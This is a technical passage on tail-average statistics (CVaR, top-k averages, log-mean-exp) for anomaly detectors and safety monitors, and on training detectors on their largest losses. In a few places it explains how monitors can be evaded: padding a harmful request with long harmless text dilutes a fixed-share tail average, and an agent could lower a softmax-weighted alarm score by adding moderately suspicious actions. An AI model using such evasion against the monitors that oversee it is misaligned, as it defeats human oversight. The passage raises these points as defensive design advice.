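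Published formulas often leave out the fraction, which can give strange results on short lists. *Asymptotics for the expected shortfall* (Zwingmann and Holzmann, 2016) gives both the exact formula and a simpler one that adds up all the scores from the boundary outwards and divides by nα. For list A, the simpler formula gives (0.9 + 0.7)/1.5 = 1.07, which is higher than any score in the list. The estimator in *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation* (Prashanth, Jagannathan and Kolla, 2019) rounds the boundary position the other way, so it adds up only the top score and gives 0.9/1.5 = 0.6. Both papers are about large samples, so neither is wrong, and Zwingmann and Holzmann prove that the gap between their two formulas shrinks like 1/n. Anyone who copies such a formula into a detector for short texts should divide by the number of scores added up, or use the exact version.

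Banks face the same choice. An exact 2.5% tail of 253 scenarios would hold 6.325 of them, but the rule, as Bouchard and colleagues describe it, averages the worst six. Dropping the fraction can only raise the average, because it leaves out the mildest part of the tail.

### Convergence

If the scores are independent draws from one distribution, their tail average converges to that distribution's CVaR with probability 1 as the number of scores grows. This result, due to Acerbi and Tasche, requires only a finite expected loss, and it holds even if the distribution doesn't have a single well-defined quantile.

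The loan from the previous section, which loses 100 with probability 4%, has no such quantile at α = 4%, and its sample quantile keeps switching between 0 and 100. Its tail average still converges, because the number of zeros in the tail grows only like the square root of the number of loans, so their share of the tail shrinks. Among 10,000 such loans we expect 400 defaults, give or take about 20. With 380 defaults, 20 of the 400 places in the tail hold zeros and the average is 95. Among a million loans, a typical shortfall is about 200 defaults in a tail of 40,000, and the average is 99.5.

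Acerbi and Tasche note that the mean of all losses at least as bad as the sample quantile can fail to converge here. This mean is 3.8 with 380 defaults and 100 with 420.

### Why small samples come out low

For small n, the sample tail average underestimates the true CVaR on average. This follows from the minimisation formula when nα is a whole number or the program uses the exact fractional version. If we fix λ at the true VaR, the expected value of the sample expression is the true CVaR. The minimum of the sample expression is never higher than its value at that λ, and is usually lower, so the expected value of the minimum is at most the true CVaR.

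For scores distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, CVaR(0.1) is 0.95, but the expected top-2 average of 20 scores is 0.929, and the expected top-20 average of 200 scores is 0.948. This downward bias also affects comparisons between items, even when the goal is not to estimate CVaR. At a fixed α, a short document of ordinary sentences tends to get a lower tail average than a long one with the same kind of sentences.

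When harm is rare and severe, the average bias understates how far off a single estimate can be. Suppose each session has a 0.1% chance of causing a harm of 1 and otherwise causes none, so CVaR(0.01) is 0.1. With 100 sessions, the tail is the single worst session, and the expected estimate is 0.095, close to the true value. But about 90% of such samples contain no harmful session and give an estimate of 0, while the rest give 1.

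A threshold fixed in advance also makes estimates too low. *Rare event simulation for electronic circuit design* (2021) derives the bias for an estimator that averages the values above such a threshold and returns zero if there are none. The expected estimate falls short of the true value by a fraction equal to the probability that no value in the sample exceeds the threshold. If the true probability of a score exceeding the threshold is 5%, the shortfall is 36% for 20 scores and 0.6% for 100.

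The usual correction is the bootstrap. The analyst draws many new lists from the original one, with replacement, and computes the tail average of each. The analyst then adds back their average shortfall from the original tail average, which estimates the bias. *Mitigating optimistic bias in entropic risk estimation and optimization* (2024) credits Kim and Hardy (2007) with this correction for VaR and the tail expectation, but warns that the corrected figures still tend to be too low. A resampled list can't contain a score worse than the worst in the original. *Estimating and backtesting risk under heavy tails* (2022) gets better results for VaR, even with very small samples, by fitting a heavy-tailed distribution and applying a bootstrap correction to that.

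Errors in the scores themselves push the tail average up instead. List B has twenty scores of 0.15. If a detector adds an error of +0.1 or −0.1 to each, with equal probability, at least two of the scores will almost certainly become 0.25. The top-2 average is then 0.25, although the errors tend to cancel in the mean of all twenty. A noisy detector can therefore overstate the tail of every item it scores, and more scores make this worse because large errors have more chances to occur.

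### Only the scores in the tail count

Changing a score below the boundary has no effect on the tail average unless the score crosses it. This is why a sample of 1,000 scores at α = 0.05 is closer to a sample of 50 than to one of 1,000. Zwingmann and Holzmann's result makes this precise. For large n the estimate is approximately normal around the true CVaR, and its squared standard error is

[ σ² + (1 − α)(CVaR − VaR)² ] / (nα),

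where σ² is the variance of the scores within the tail. The second term reflects our uncertainty about where the tail begins. For scores from a standard normal distribution at α = 0.05, σ² is 0.138 and the second term is 0.166, so the two matter about equally.

With 1,000 normal scores, the standard errors are:

| Tail fraction α | Scores in the tail | Standard error of VaR | Standard error of CVaR |
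|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 0.054 | 0.061 |
| 5% | 50 | 0.067 | 0.078 |
| 1% | 10 | 0.118 | 0.145 |

The ordinary mean of the same scores has a standard error of 0.032. An analyst would need about 6,000 scores to estimate CVaR(0.05) that accurately.

Zwingmann and Holzmann show that an estimate of the tail average that uses the true VaR can have a larger variance than one that estimates the VaR from the data. The first estimate adds up all the scores above the true VaR and divides by nα. In the normal example at α = 5%, its standard error is 0.29, nearly four times that of the top-50 average. It varies more because the number of scores above a fixed boundary changes from sample to sample, whereas the top-50 average always contains 50. If 57 scores exceed the boundary instead of 50, which is quite ordinary, the estimate rises by about 14%.

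Zwingmann and Holzmann report that Song Xi Chen studied a smoothed version of the tail average in 2008, found that it did not improve mean squared error, and recommended the simple average. *Performance-based regularization in mean-CVaR portfolio optimization* (2011) proves that the minimisation formula and the sorted list lead to the same limiting distribution, so the choice between them is a matter of convenience.

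All of this assumes that the scores in the tail have a finite variance. Statisticians describe heavy tails by a tail index γ, where the probability of a score above x falls roughly as x^(−1/γ). *Asymptotic Normality of the Conditional Value-at-Risk based Pickands Estimator* (2024) notes that CVaR exists for γ below 1, but that the normal approximation requires γ below 1/2. For γ between 1/2 and 1, the standard error above is meaningless even though CVaR exists. This is hard to detect from the data, because any finite list of scores has a finite variance.

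### Guarantees for a given sample size

The normal approximation is meant for large samples, and a tail of ten scores is too small for it. Several researchers have therefore proved bounds that hold for every sample size n. For safety, the important bound is the upper one, which limits how far the true tail average could exceed the sample's.

**Bounded scores.** Brown (2007), in *Large deviations bounds for estimating conditional value-at-risk*, proved that for bounded variables the probability of an error of a given size falls exponentially with n. A later bound, from *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (2020), applies to scores between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, and with L = ln(1/δ), the true CVaR (C below) exceeds the sample value by at most

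max( √(12CL/(5nα)), 3L/(nα) ) + C × ( √(L/(2nα)) + L/(3nα) ).

The bound depends on the sample size n only through nα, the number of scores in the tail. If C is 0.2 and we want 95% confidence, 50 tail scores give a margin of 0.26, which is useless because the sample value can't be more than 0.2 too low anyway. With 1,000 tail scores, which requires 20,000 scores in total at α = 0.05, the margin is 0.05. The paper points out that we can't compute the bound directly because C is unknown.

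An operator can compute an upper bound on CVaR from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality. With probability 1 − δ, for δ up to one half, the true share of scores above any level exceeds the observed share by at most ε = √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). The worst distribution consistent with this limit has a share ε of its scores at the highest possible value, 1, and the rest of its tail matches the top of the sample. For 1,000 scores and 95% confidence, ε is 3.9%. At α = 5%, more than three quarters of the tail could then be ones, so the upper bound on CVaR is at least 0.77 even if every observed score was 0. For 20,000 scores, the upper bound is at least 0.17.

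Thomas and Learned-Miller (2019), in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk*, compared their new bounds with Brown's. Their lower bound is always tighter. Their upper bound was tighter in most of their experiments, although it widens like 1/α as the tail shrinks, while Brown's widens like 1/√α. They originally stated that their upper bound didn't depend on the highest possible score, but Thomas (2020), in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk Errata*, corrected this to the lowest possible score. The bound still depends on the highest possible score, which restricts its use in anomaly detection because many anomaly scores, such as negative log-probabilities, have no upper limit.

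The same arithmetic applies when the test set differs from the deployment data. If the share of scores above any level differs by at most one percentage point between the two, CVaR(0.05) can still differ by 0.01/0.05 = 0.2 when scores range from 0 to 1. *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (2025) and *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) prove bounds that combine this kind of discrepancy with ordinary sampling error.

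**Light tails.** If the scores have no upper limit, a guarantee for CVaR needs an assumption about how quickly extreme scores become rare. *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (2018) points out that a guarantee for VaR does not. For CVaR, Prashanth and colleagues assume a light tail, in which the probability of a score beyond t falls at least exponentially with t. The probability of a small error e or more is then at most 6 exp(−c n α² e²), where c depends on the distribution. Because n is multiplied by α² rather than α, the guarantee weakens faster as α shrinks than the standard error suggests. The 2020 PAC-Bayesian paper conjectured that α could replace α² in its own bounds of this type, as it can for bounded scores.

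For heavy-tailed scores, Prashanth and colleagues assume only that the average of |S|^p is below a known number u, for some p between 1 and 2. They change the estimator to ignore the i-th score if it is above (u i / ln(1/δ))^(1/p). Halving the error then takes four times as much data when p = 2, as usual, and eight times as much when p = 1.5.

I would be reluctant to use this estimator for safety reports. The cutoff rises with i, so the result depends on the order of the scores. With p = 2, u = 4 and δ = 0.05, a score of 20 is discarded unless it arrives 300th or later. Like any automatic trimming, the estimator may also discard a score that came from a real disaster.

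### When the list is not a sample

Everything since the heading on convergence treats the scores as independent draws from a distribution, but an alarm on one item doesn't need that assumption. The top-k average of a document's sentence scores describes that list exactly, and it has no standard error unless the scores themselves are noisy. The bank's six worst scenarios are similar. Bouchard and colleagues stress that the regulator's procedure fixes the 253 scenarios, so there is no distribution of scenarios to estimate and the only uncertainty is in the simulated loss for each.

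Using the tail average as an estimate, for example of how badly a camera system performs on roads in general, causes problems because scores within one item depend on each other. In a ten-second clip at 30 frames per second, the worst 5% is 15 frames, and a single cyclist in view for half a second can fill all of them. The standard error formula would count these frames as 15 separate observations of bad driving conditions instead of one.

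If 1,000 standard normal scores consist of 100 independent values, each repeated ten times, the worst 50 scores contain only five different values. The standard error of CVaR(0.05) is then 0.25, compared with 0.078 for 1,000 independent scores. The tail average still converges as the number of independent values grows, but the 1,000 scores give only as much precision as 100 independent ones. Real sequences fall between this extreme and independence, depending on how long an unusual event typically lasts.

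The simplest remedy is to resample whole items. Suppose a team has 200 documents of 500 sentences each and wants the CVaR of sentence scores across its service. The team draws 200 documents with replacement, pools their sentences, computes the tail average, and repeats this many times. The spread of the results reflects how much the documents differ. Resampling the 100,000 sentences individually would treat neighbouring sentences as unrelated and give an error estimate that is much too small. If most of the tail comes from three documents, adding sentences to each document will not solve the problem, and the team needs more documents.

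## Choosing between the mean, the top-k average and the maximum

The best summary for an alarm depends mostly on how many of an item's scores the anomaly raises. To quantify this, suppose each ordinary item has 1,000 independent scores drawn from a standard normal distribution. The summaries then behave as follows.

| Summary | Average on ordinary items | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | 0.032 |
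| Top-100 average | 1.75 | 0.061 |
| Top-10 average | 2.65 | 0.145 |
| Maximum | 3.24 | 0.351 |

The mean's standard deviation is 1/√1000. The figures for the two tail averages come from the large-sample formula in the previous section. Manistre and Hancock (2005), in *Variance of the CTE Estimator*, derived a simple formula of this kind for insurers and showed that it also works well in finite samples. The figures for the maximum come from the exact distribution of the largest of 1,000 normal values.

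If an anomaly raises some of the scores, we can measure how far each summary moves in units of its own standard deviation. A shift of 1 is hard to tell from ordinary variation, while a shift of 5 is easy to spot.

**In a burst, ten scores go up by 3.** The mean rises by 10 × 3/1000 = 0.03, which is 0.95 standard deviations. The ten raised scores now average 3, but they still vary, so only about six of them reach the top ten. The top-10 average rises from 2.65 to about 3.35, a shift of 0.70/0.145 = 4.8 standard deviations. The highest of ten normal values is on average 1.54 above their mean, so the highest raised score is about 4.54. An ordinary score is occasionally higher, so the maximum averages 4.55, a shift of (4.55 − 3.24)/0.351 = 3.7 standard deviations.

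When a spike sets one score to 5, the mean rises by only 0.005. In the top-10 average, the 5 replaces the tenth-highest score, which is usually about 2.34, so the average rises by (5 − 2.34)/10 = 0.27, or 1.8 standard deviations. The maximum rises by 1.76, or 5.0 standard deviations.

**A drift: every score goes up by 0.2.** All the summaries rise by 0.2, and the one with the least noise wins.

| Anomaly | Mean | Top-100 average | Top-10 average | Maximum |
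|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten scores raised by 3 | 0.95 | 2.7 | **4.8** | 3.7 |
| One score at 5 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.8 | **5.0** |
| All scores raised by 0.2 | **6.3** | 3.3 | 1.4 | 0.6 |

The top-10 average performs best when the event is about as long as the tail being averaged. An approximate match is enough. For the burst, the top-5 average does about as well as the top-10, and the top-20 average still shifts by about 4.3. Performance drops much more when the tail length is wrong by a factor of ten, as the top-100 column shows.

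Comparing the measures in standard deviations slightly overstates how well the maximum detects bursts, because its distribution on ordinary items has a long upper tail. To keep the false-alarm rate at 1%, the threshold must be 2.3 standard deviations above the average on ordinary items for the mean, but 2.9 for the maximum. At that false-alarm rate, the mean catches about 8% of bursts, the maximum about 67% and the top-10 average roughly 90%.

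The best summary also varies with the type of danger on real roads. Lyu, Fu and Bayen (2026), in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Multi-Agent Trajectory Prediction via Transformer-Based Models*, found that the maximum was best at tracking time-to-collision and the mean at tracking sideways movement.

### How sparse is sparse?

*Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) studies the same problem for very long lists. It takes n normally distributed scores, raises a small fraction of them by the same amount, and examines which tests can detect the change. The raised scores are typically lower than the highest ordinary ones, so none stands out alone. If fewer than about √n scores are raised, the sum of all the scores does not change noticeably. The maximum does as well as any test when at most about n^(1/4) are raised, and worse than the best tests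 when more are. For n = 1,000 these limits are about 32 and 6, and the burst of ten lies between them. The limits are for n growing without bound, so at 1,000 they are only a rough guide.

Donoho and Jin's own test, higher criticism, takes its name from a story by the statistician John Tukey, in which a psychologist reports that 11 of 250 tests were significant at the 5% level and a senior colleague points out that chance alone would give 12.5. Higher criticism makes this comparison at many cut-offs. At each one, it counts the scores above the cut-off, subtracts the count expected from an ordinary item and divides by the standard deviation of that count. The largest result is the test statistic. As the number of scores grows, the test detects everything that the best possible test could detect, and the user doesn't have to specify how many scores the anomaly raises or by how much.

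They found that when the raise is weak, the best cut-off is twice the raise, well above the typical raised score. Few raised scores exceed that cut-off, but ordinary scores become rare even faster as the cut-off rises. So for weak anomalies, a tail somewhat smaller than the event can be the better choice.

These results assume that all affected scores rise by the same amount, but real events are usually uneven. *Optimality of the max test for detecting sparse signals* (2020) lets the size of the increase vary. When only a few scores are affected and the sizes have a tail at least as heavy as a normal distribution's, the maximum is asymptotically optimal. With much heavier tails, it also outperforms a modified version of higher criticism. The maximum is therefore better suited to an agent that does one terrible thing and several mildly odd ones than to the burst in the table.

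Sums can do badly when real effects are sparse, even if they emphasise large values. *Global testing under sparse alternatives* (2010) compares the maximum with analysis of variance, which adds up squares. When very few of p groups have real effects, those effects must be about p^(1/4) in size for analysis of variance to detect them, but only about √(2 ln p) for the maximum. For 10,000 groups, these sizes are about 10 and 4.3.

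In *Weakly-supervised Video Anomaly Detection with Robust Temporal Feature Magnitude Learning*, Tian, Pang and colleagues (2021) score each snippet of a surveillance video and average the top k scores. They prove that the expected gap between the averages for an abnormal and a normal video does not shrink as k rises to the number of abnormal snippets, but approaches zero as k grows without limit.

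The first half of the theorem depends on an assumed formula in which the share of abnormal snippets in the top k rises with k until k reaches the number of abnormal snippets. For the burst, the raw gap instead falls from 1.31 for the maximum to 0.70 for the top-10 average. The top-10 average does better because its noise falls faster, from 0.351 to 0.145. The advice to set k near the length of the event still holds, but for this reason rather than the theorem's.

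### A fixed number or a fixed share

When items differ in length, the detector's designer has to choose whether the tail is always the top 10 scores or always the top 1%. Both rules select 10 scores from an item with 1,000, but the 1% rule selects 100 from an item with 10,000.

With a fixed k, longer items look more anomalous. For standard normal scores, the top-10 average is about 2.67 for 1,000 scores and 3.37 for 10,000. (These are CVaR at 1% and 0.1%, and the sample averages are about 0.02 lower.) A harmless document of 10,000 scores therefore gets about the same result as a document of 1,000 in which a burst raises ten scores by 3. Doubling the length from 1,000 to 2,000 raises the average by about 1.6 of its standard deviations.

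Averaging a fixed share of the scores removes this problem, since the average of the top 1% stays near 2.67 at any length. But a burst of fixed length then has less effect in a longer item. With 10,000 scores, the top 1% is 100 scores, and the burst shifts their average by only 1.7 standard deviations, compared with 4.8 in the shorter item. Someone who wants to hide a harmful request from such a monitor can paste a long harmless text around it.

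The top-10 average loses less if each item is compared with ordinary items of the same length. In 10,000 scores, the burst raises it from 3.37 to 3.69, a shift of about 2.7. Some loss is unavoidable because a longer item gives ordinary scores more chances to be high. In most safety uses, the harmless remainder doesn't make the event any less harmful, which favours a fixed k with a correction for length. A fixed share is better for measuring what proportion of an item is bad, such as how much of a journey a car spent too close to others.

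### Three compromises

The correction for length can be a simple standardisation:

Z = (T(k) − m(n)) / s(n),

where m(n) and s(n) are the average and standard deviation of the top-k average on ordinary items of length n. It is safer to estimate both from real ordinary items, grouped by length, than to take them from normal theory, because neighbouring scores are rarely independent. Very long items are often scarce, and then the estimates for them are poor. A related quantity has a long history in statistics. Nagaraja (1982), in *Some Nondegenerate Limit Laws for the Selection Differential*, subtracts the population mean from the top-k average and divides by the population standard deviation. He used its limiting distributions to build tables for testing outliers.

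A second option is to use the order of the scores, which the top-k average ignores. The maximum of rolling means, one of the summaries defined in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), averages every run of w neighbouring scores and keeps the highest average:

R(w) = max over i of (sᵢ + sᵢ₊₁ + … + sᵢ₊w₋₁) / w.

Here s₁, s₂, … are in their original order, not sorted. If the ten scores of the burst are neighbours, one window of ten contains them all and averages about 3. On an ordinary item the highest window averages about 1, because averaging ten scores reduces the noise by a factor of √10. The burst therefore raises the highest window average by roughly 15 standard deviations, three times the shift in the top-10 average. If the ten scores are scattered, most windows contain at most one of them and the advantage disappears, while the top-10 average still rises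 by 4.8 standard deviations. The advantage is also smaller when a detector's errors persist from one score to the next, because averaging neighbours then removes less noise.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) use a probe (a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations) that applies learned weights to the tokens within each ten-token window. On very long prompts, it missed 3.03% of attacks and flagged 1.23% of ordinary traffic, whereas a probe that averaged over the whole prompt missed 99.13% of attacks and one that relied on single-token maxima flagged 82.14% of ordinary traffic.

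A monitor can also try several values of k. Raw averages for different k are not comparable, so the monitor first converts each one to a p-value, the share of ordinary items with an average at least as high. It then takes the smallest p-value. Geneticists use this idea in a method called the adaptive rank truncated product. *rPCMP*, a paper on combining p-values, describes the method as multiplying the K smallest p-values for several candidate values of K. *Comparison of Methods for Competitive Tests of Pathway Analysis* describes the next step, choosing the K whose product is most significant. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so this is the same as trying several top-k averages of −ln p.

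The smallest of several p-values falls below a given threshold more often than any one of them does, so the threshold has to be stricter. With three summaries and a total false-alarm rate of 1%, a cautious rule gives each a rate of 0.33%. For the mean, this raises the threshold from 2.3 to 2.7 standard deviations. The increase matters little in the example, because at least one of the mean, the top-10 average and the maximum always shifts by at least 4.8. *Optimality of the max test for detecting sparse signals* reports simulations in which a similar test, combining the maximum with a sum of squares, performs well for both sparse and widespread signals.

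### Smooth alternatives

A top-k average counts the k-th score fully and the next one not at all. Two common summaries replace this cut-off with weights that grow exponentially with the score. Both have a sharpness parameter β > 0, which some authors write as 1/τ, where τ is the temperature. The softmax-weighted mean is

F(β) = Σ sᵢ exp(βsᵢ) / Σ exp(βsᵢ),

and log-mean-exp is

G(β) = (1/β) × ln[ (1/n) Σ exp(βsᵢ) ].

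Log-mean-exp has been invented more than once. *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning* (2016) calls it mellowmax, and *LogAvgExp Provides a Principled and Performant Global Pooling Operator* (Lowe, Trappenberg and Oore, 2021) uses it in image classifiers.

The softmax-weighted average and log-mean-exp both approach the mean as β goes to 0. In the softmax-weighted average, each weight approaches 1/n. In log-mean-exp, exp(βsᵢ) is close to 1 + βsᵢ for small β, so the average inside the logarithm is about 1 + β × mean. Its logarithm is about β × mean, and dividing by β leaves the mean.

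As β grows, both approach the maximum, M. For the softmax-weighted mean, a score that is a distance d below M has exp(−βd) times the weight of M, which vanishes. For log-mean-exp, we can take M out of the sum:

G(β) = M + (1/β) × ln[ (1/n) Σ exp(β(sᵢ − M)) ].

The average inside the brackets lies between 1/n and 1, so G(β) lies between M − (ln n)/β and M, and it approaches M as β grows. *Unifying Value Iteration, Advantage Learning, and Dynamic Policy Programming* (2017) proves that the softmax-weighted mean is at least as large as log-mean-exp at the same β and exceeds it by at most (ln n)/β.

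Lists A and C from the start show the transition. List A has one score of 0.9, one of 0.7 and eighteen of 0.05, and list C has one score of 0.9 and nineteen of 0.05.

| β | Log-mean-exp, A | Log-mean-exp, C | Softmax-weighted, A | Softmax-weighted, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| → 0 (mean) | 0.125 | 0.0925 | 0.125 | 0.0925 |
| 1 | 0.157 | 0.115 | 0.195 | 0.143 |
| 3 | 0.263 | 0.205 | 0.458 | 0.392 |
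| 10 | 0.613 | 0.601 | 0.874 | 0.897 |
| → ∞ (maximum) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

At β = 10 the softmax-weighted mean ranks C above A, although A is the same list with one score raised from 0.05 to 0.7. The 0.7 takes weight away from the 0.9 and pulls the mean down. Raising a score lowers the softmax-weighted mean whenever the score is more than 1/β below that mean. The measure therefore violates monotonicity, the one axiom a ranking needs, and an agent could lower its alarm score by adding some moderately suspicious actions to a very suspicious one. This seems a good reason to avoid softmax weighting in a safety monitor unless the weights come from something other than the scores.

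Log-mean-exp doesn't have this defect. Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *SRP*, use it to warn of failures in self-driving software. They show that it always lies between the mean and the maximum, and that its sensitivity to each score is that score's softmax weight, which is never negative. However, it is not positively homogeneous, so changing from a 0–1 scale to a 0–100 scale requires dividing β by 100, whereas a top-k average needs no such adjustment.

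The division by n inside the logarithm matters when items differ in length. Lowe and colleagues point out that the result otherwise grows with the number of scores. Liang and colleagues note that dividing by n keeps the result unchanged when a whole list is repeated. Adding only ordinary scores still lowers the result, but slowly. When one high score dominates the sum, doubling the length this way lowers log-mean-exp by (ln 2)/β. At β = 10, adding twenty more scores of 0.05 to list C lowers log-mean-exp from 0.601 to 0.532, while the top-10% average falls from 0.475 to 0.2625.

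### Choosing k

The expected duration of the harmful event gives a starting value for k. The noise in single scores and the number of validation cases determine how far to move from it.

1. **Count the scores in the shortest event that the monitor must catch.** The cyclist in the earlier video example fills 15 frames, and a single destructive command is one action. The shortest event matters most because a tail much longer than the event dilutes it, while a tail that is too short for a longer event only adds some noise. Call this number d and start with k = d.

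2. **Find out how high and how long false spikes are.** Look at the highest scores in ordinary items and check which are detector errors. A spike of height g lasting r scores raises the top-k average by up to rg/k. If the alarm threshold is 0.2 above the usual tail average and single-score errors reach 0.8, k has to be more than 4. If this minimum is well above d, no value of k will work, because the summary can't distinguish a short event from an error. The team then needs a better detector, or a second one that rescores the suspicious passages.

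3. **Check the order and the length.** If harmful scores come in one unbroken run, try rolling means with w = d as well. If some items are more than about twice as long as others, standardise by length or divide long items into segments of equal length. An item with ten segments has ten chances of a false alarm, so each segment needs a stricter threshold.

4. **Compare a few widely spaced values on validation cases.** For d = 10, these might be 3, 10 and 30. Finer steps are rarely worthwhile, since the top-5 and top-10 averages did about equally well on the burst. With 20 harmful cases, a detection rate of 80% has a standard error of 9 percentage points. Two values of k tested on the same cases differ only in the cases that one catches and the other misses. If there are six such cases and all favour the same k, chance would produce a split that lopsided about 3% of the time. With fewer than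 six, keep k = d unless step 2 rules it out. The final threshold and error rates need data that played no part in this choice.

5. **If d could be anything from one score to the whole item, combine summaries.** The maximum, one intermediate top-k average and the mean cover the range, with p-values from ordinary items to put them on one scale. The same three are a sensible default for a team that has no harmful cases at all, because the p-values require only ordinary data.

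## Training a detector on its largest losses

A top-k average can also be used to train the detector. In training, a loss function measures how wrong the model is on each example, and an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average loss. Holland and Tanabe (2021), in *Learning criteria going beyond the usual risk*, point out that a model with the lowest possible average loss may still fail on rare but catastrophic events. If a detector has a loss of 3 on the 1% of examples that show attacks and 0.05 on the rest, its average loss is only about 0.08.

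Training on the tail means lowering the average of the largest losses rather than the average of all losses. This tail is taken across training examples, so it is more like the tail across all sessions in a deployment than the tail across scores within one session.

### The average top-k loss

Fan, Lyu and colleagues proposed this objective for ordinary classifiers in *Learning with Average Top-k Loss* (2017). It averages the k largest of the n training losses, so it equals the maximum loss at k = 1 and the usual average at k = n. Like CVaR, it is convex in the losses. For a linear classifier with a standard loss, it is also convex in the classifier's weights, so gradient descent can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. An earlier proposal, which used only the k-th largest loss, lacks this convexity. None of these objectives is convex in the weights of a deep network, so the advantage is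 limited to simple models such as linear probes.

Fan and colleagues avoid sorting by using the minimisation formula for CVaR, with a running boundary λ. Each step draws one random example. If its loss is above λ, the algorithm updates the weights to reduce that loss and raises λ a little. Otherwise, the example only lowers λ. With k/n = 0.1, each rise is nine times as large as each fall, so λ settles where about one loss in ten exceeds it.

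The experiments tested linear classifiers on eight small datasets, using half of each for training, a quarter for choosing k and a quarter for testing, and repeated this for ten random splits. On a dataset called Monk, with the logistic loss, the average error was 22.41% when training on the maximum, 20.46% on the mean and 16.76% on the top-k loss. On Spambase, the mean and the top-k loss both gave 8.36%. Monk has only 432 examples, so the top-k loss's gain over the mean there is about four test examples per split. The results show that tail training can lower even the ordinary error rate, but not whether it made the worst errors less severe.

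Later researchers applied the idea to examples with several labels, and to the examples and labels together. Hu and colleagues describe a popular schedule by Kawaguchi and Lu that starts with k = n and lowers k as training accuracy rises, so that the model learns the common cases first. Hu, Wang and Lyu (2022), in *Rank-based Decomposable Losses in Machine Learning*, group losses of this kind into eight families and warn that sorting can slow training on large datasets.

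### A gradient step on the tail

Training a neural network on CVaR requires its gradient, the direction in which a small change of parameters raises it fastest. The minimisation formula gives a short derivation. At its minimum, a tiny change in λ makes no difference, so we can hold λ fixed and look only at the losses above it:

gradient of CVaR(α) = average gradient of the losses above VaR(α).

Glassner, Gispan and colleagues (2019), in *Closing the gap towards end-to-end autonomous vehicle system*, turned this into a training step for a driving network at General Motors Israel:

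1. Run the network on a random batch of examples and compute the loss of each.
2. Find the quantile at which the worst α share of the batch begins.
3. Update the parameters with the average gradient of the examples above the quantile, and ignore the rest.

This example uses a model with one parameter, w, that outputs w as the steering angle for every image. The loss is the squared difference between w and the correct angle. The batch has ten images, and w starts at 0.

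| Correct angle | −1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of images | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Loss of each at w = 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 25 |
| Slope of each loss in w | 2 | 0 | −2 | −6 | −10 |

The average slope over all ten images is −1.6, so an ordinary step of size 0.05 moves w to 0.08. At α = 0.2, the tail consists of the losses 9 and 25. Their average slope is −8, so the same step size moves w to 0.4.

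If we continue on this batch with ever smaller steps, ordinary training converges to w = 0.8 and tail training to w = 2.

| | w = 0.8 | w = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean loss | 3.16 | 4.6 |
| Average of the two largest losses | 11.24 | 9 |
| Largest loss | 17.64 | 9 |

Tail training halves the largest loss, and the eight easier images pay for it.

Glassner and colleagues saw the same trade-off. Their network learned from a rule-based driver in a racing simulator, and most of the recorded driving was on straight road. They then trained it on losses above the 90th percentile (α = 0.1) for one extra pass through the data. Losses fell on hard cases and rose slightly on easy ones, and collisions fell from 0.83 per 100 miles to none.

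The collision result is weaker than it sounds because 0.83 collisions per 100 miles, over roughly 480 miles of test driving, is only about four collisions. If the two versions of the network were equally safe, the first version would still have all four about one time in 16. The obstacles were parked cars, and earlier design changes had already cut the rate from 183.3 to 0.83.

### Noisy updates and wrong labels

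With a batch of 64 and α = 0.1, only about six examples contribute to each update. If gradients vary as much inside the tail as outside it, the update's standard error is about three times that of an update averaged over all 64. A batch of 640 would restore the precision, but all 640 examples need a forward pass to identify the 64 with the largest losses. The backward pass runs only on those 64 and takes about twice as long per example as the forward pass, so each example that contributes requires around four times as much computation as in ordinary training.

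Very small batches also put the tail boundary in the wrong place. In a batch of ten at α = 0.1, the tail is the single largest loss. About 35% of such batches contain no example from the worst 10% of the whole dataset, so the update uses an example with a smaller loss. Carrying the boundary over from batch to batch, as Fan and colleagues do with λ, avoids this.

Wrong labels are a harder problem, because a detector that correctly recognises an attack labelled as harmless incurs a high loss. If 1% of examples are mislabelled and have the largest losses, they make up a fifth of a 5% tail and all of a 1% tail. Their share of the tail tends to grow during training, because the losses on correctly labelled examples fall.

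Suppose the angle of 5 in the worked batch should have been recorded as 0. With the correct label, ordinary training would end at w = 0.3 and tail training at w = 1. The error therefore moves the ordinary result by 0.5 and the tail result by 1.

Fan and colleagues prove a lower limit on the tail fraction, k/n. With unlimited data, a flexible model and a standard loss that falls as predictions improve, tail training can't be relied on to find the best classifier if k/n is below that classifier's own error rate. For the hinge loss, which support vector machines use, any k/n above twice the error rate is enough. So if 3% of labels are wrong at random and nothing else is uncertain, k/n has to be at least 3%, and with the hinge loss anything above 6% is safe. Training on the worst 1% would require cleaner labels.

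### Dropping the largest losses

Hu and colleagues respond to wrong labels by leaving out the m largest losses and averaging the next ones. With ℓ₁ as the largest loss and ℓₙ as the smallest, their objective is

R(m, k) = (ℓₘ₊₁ + … + ℓₖ) / (k − m).

The paper calls the numerator the sum of ranked range, which is the sum of the k largest losses minus the sum of the m largest. Each sum is convex but their difference is not, which makes optimisation harder. The paper's algorithm replaces the subtracted sum with a linear approximation at the current parameters, minimises the resulting objective, and repeats.

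On Monk, again with the logistic loss, this cut the error to 12.69%, from 16.76% with the top-k loss. A larger test used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, after the researchers randomly changed some of the training labels.

| Share of wrong labels | Mean loss | Top-k loss | Ranked range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89.69% | 89.71% | 92.42% |
| 40% | 87.77% | 87.62% | 91.87% |

The figures are accuracies on clean test images. The top-k loss did no better than the mean loss here, as we would expect when so many of the examples in the tail are wrong.

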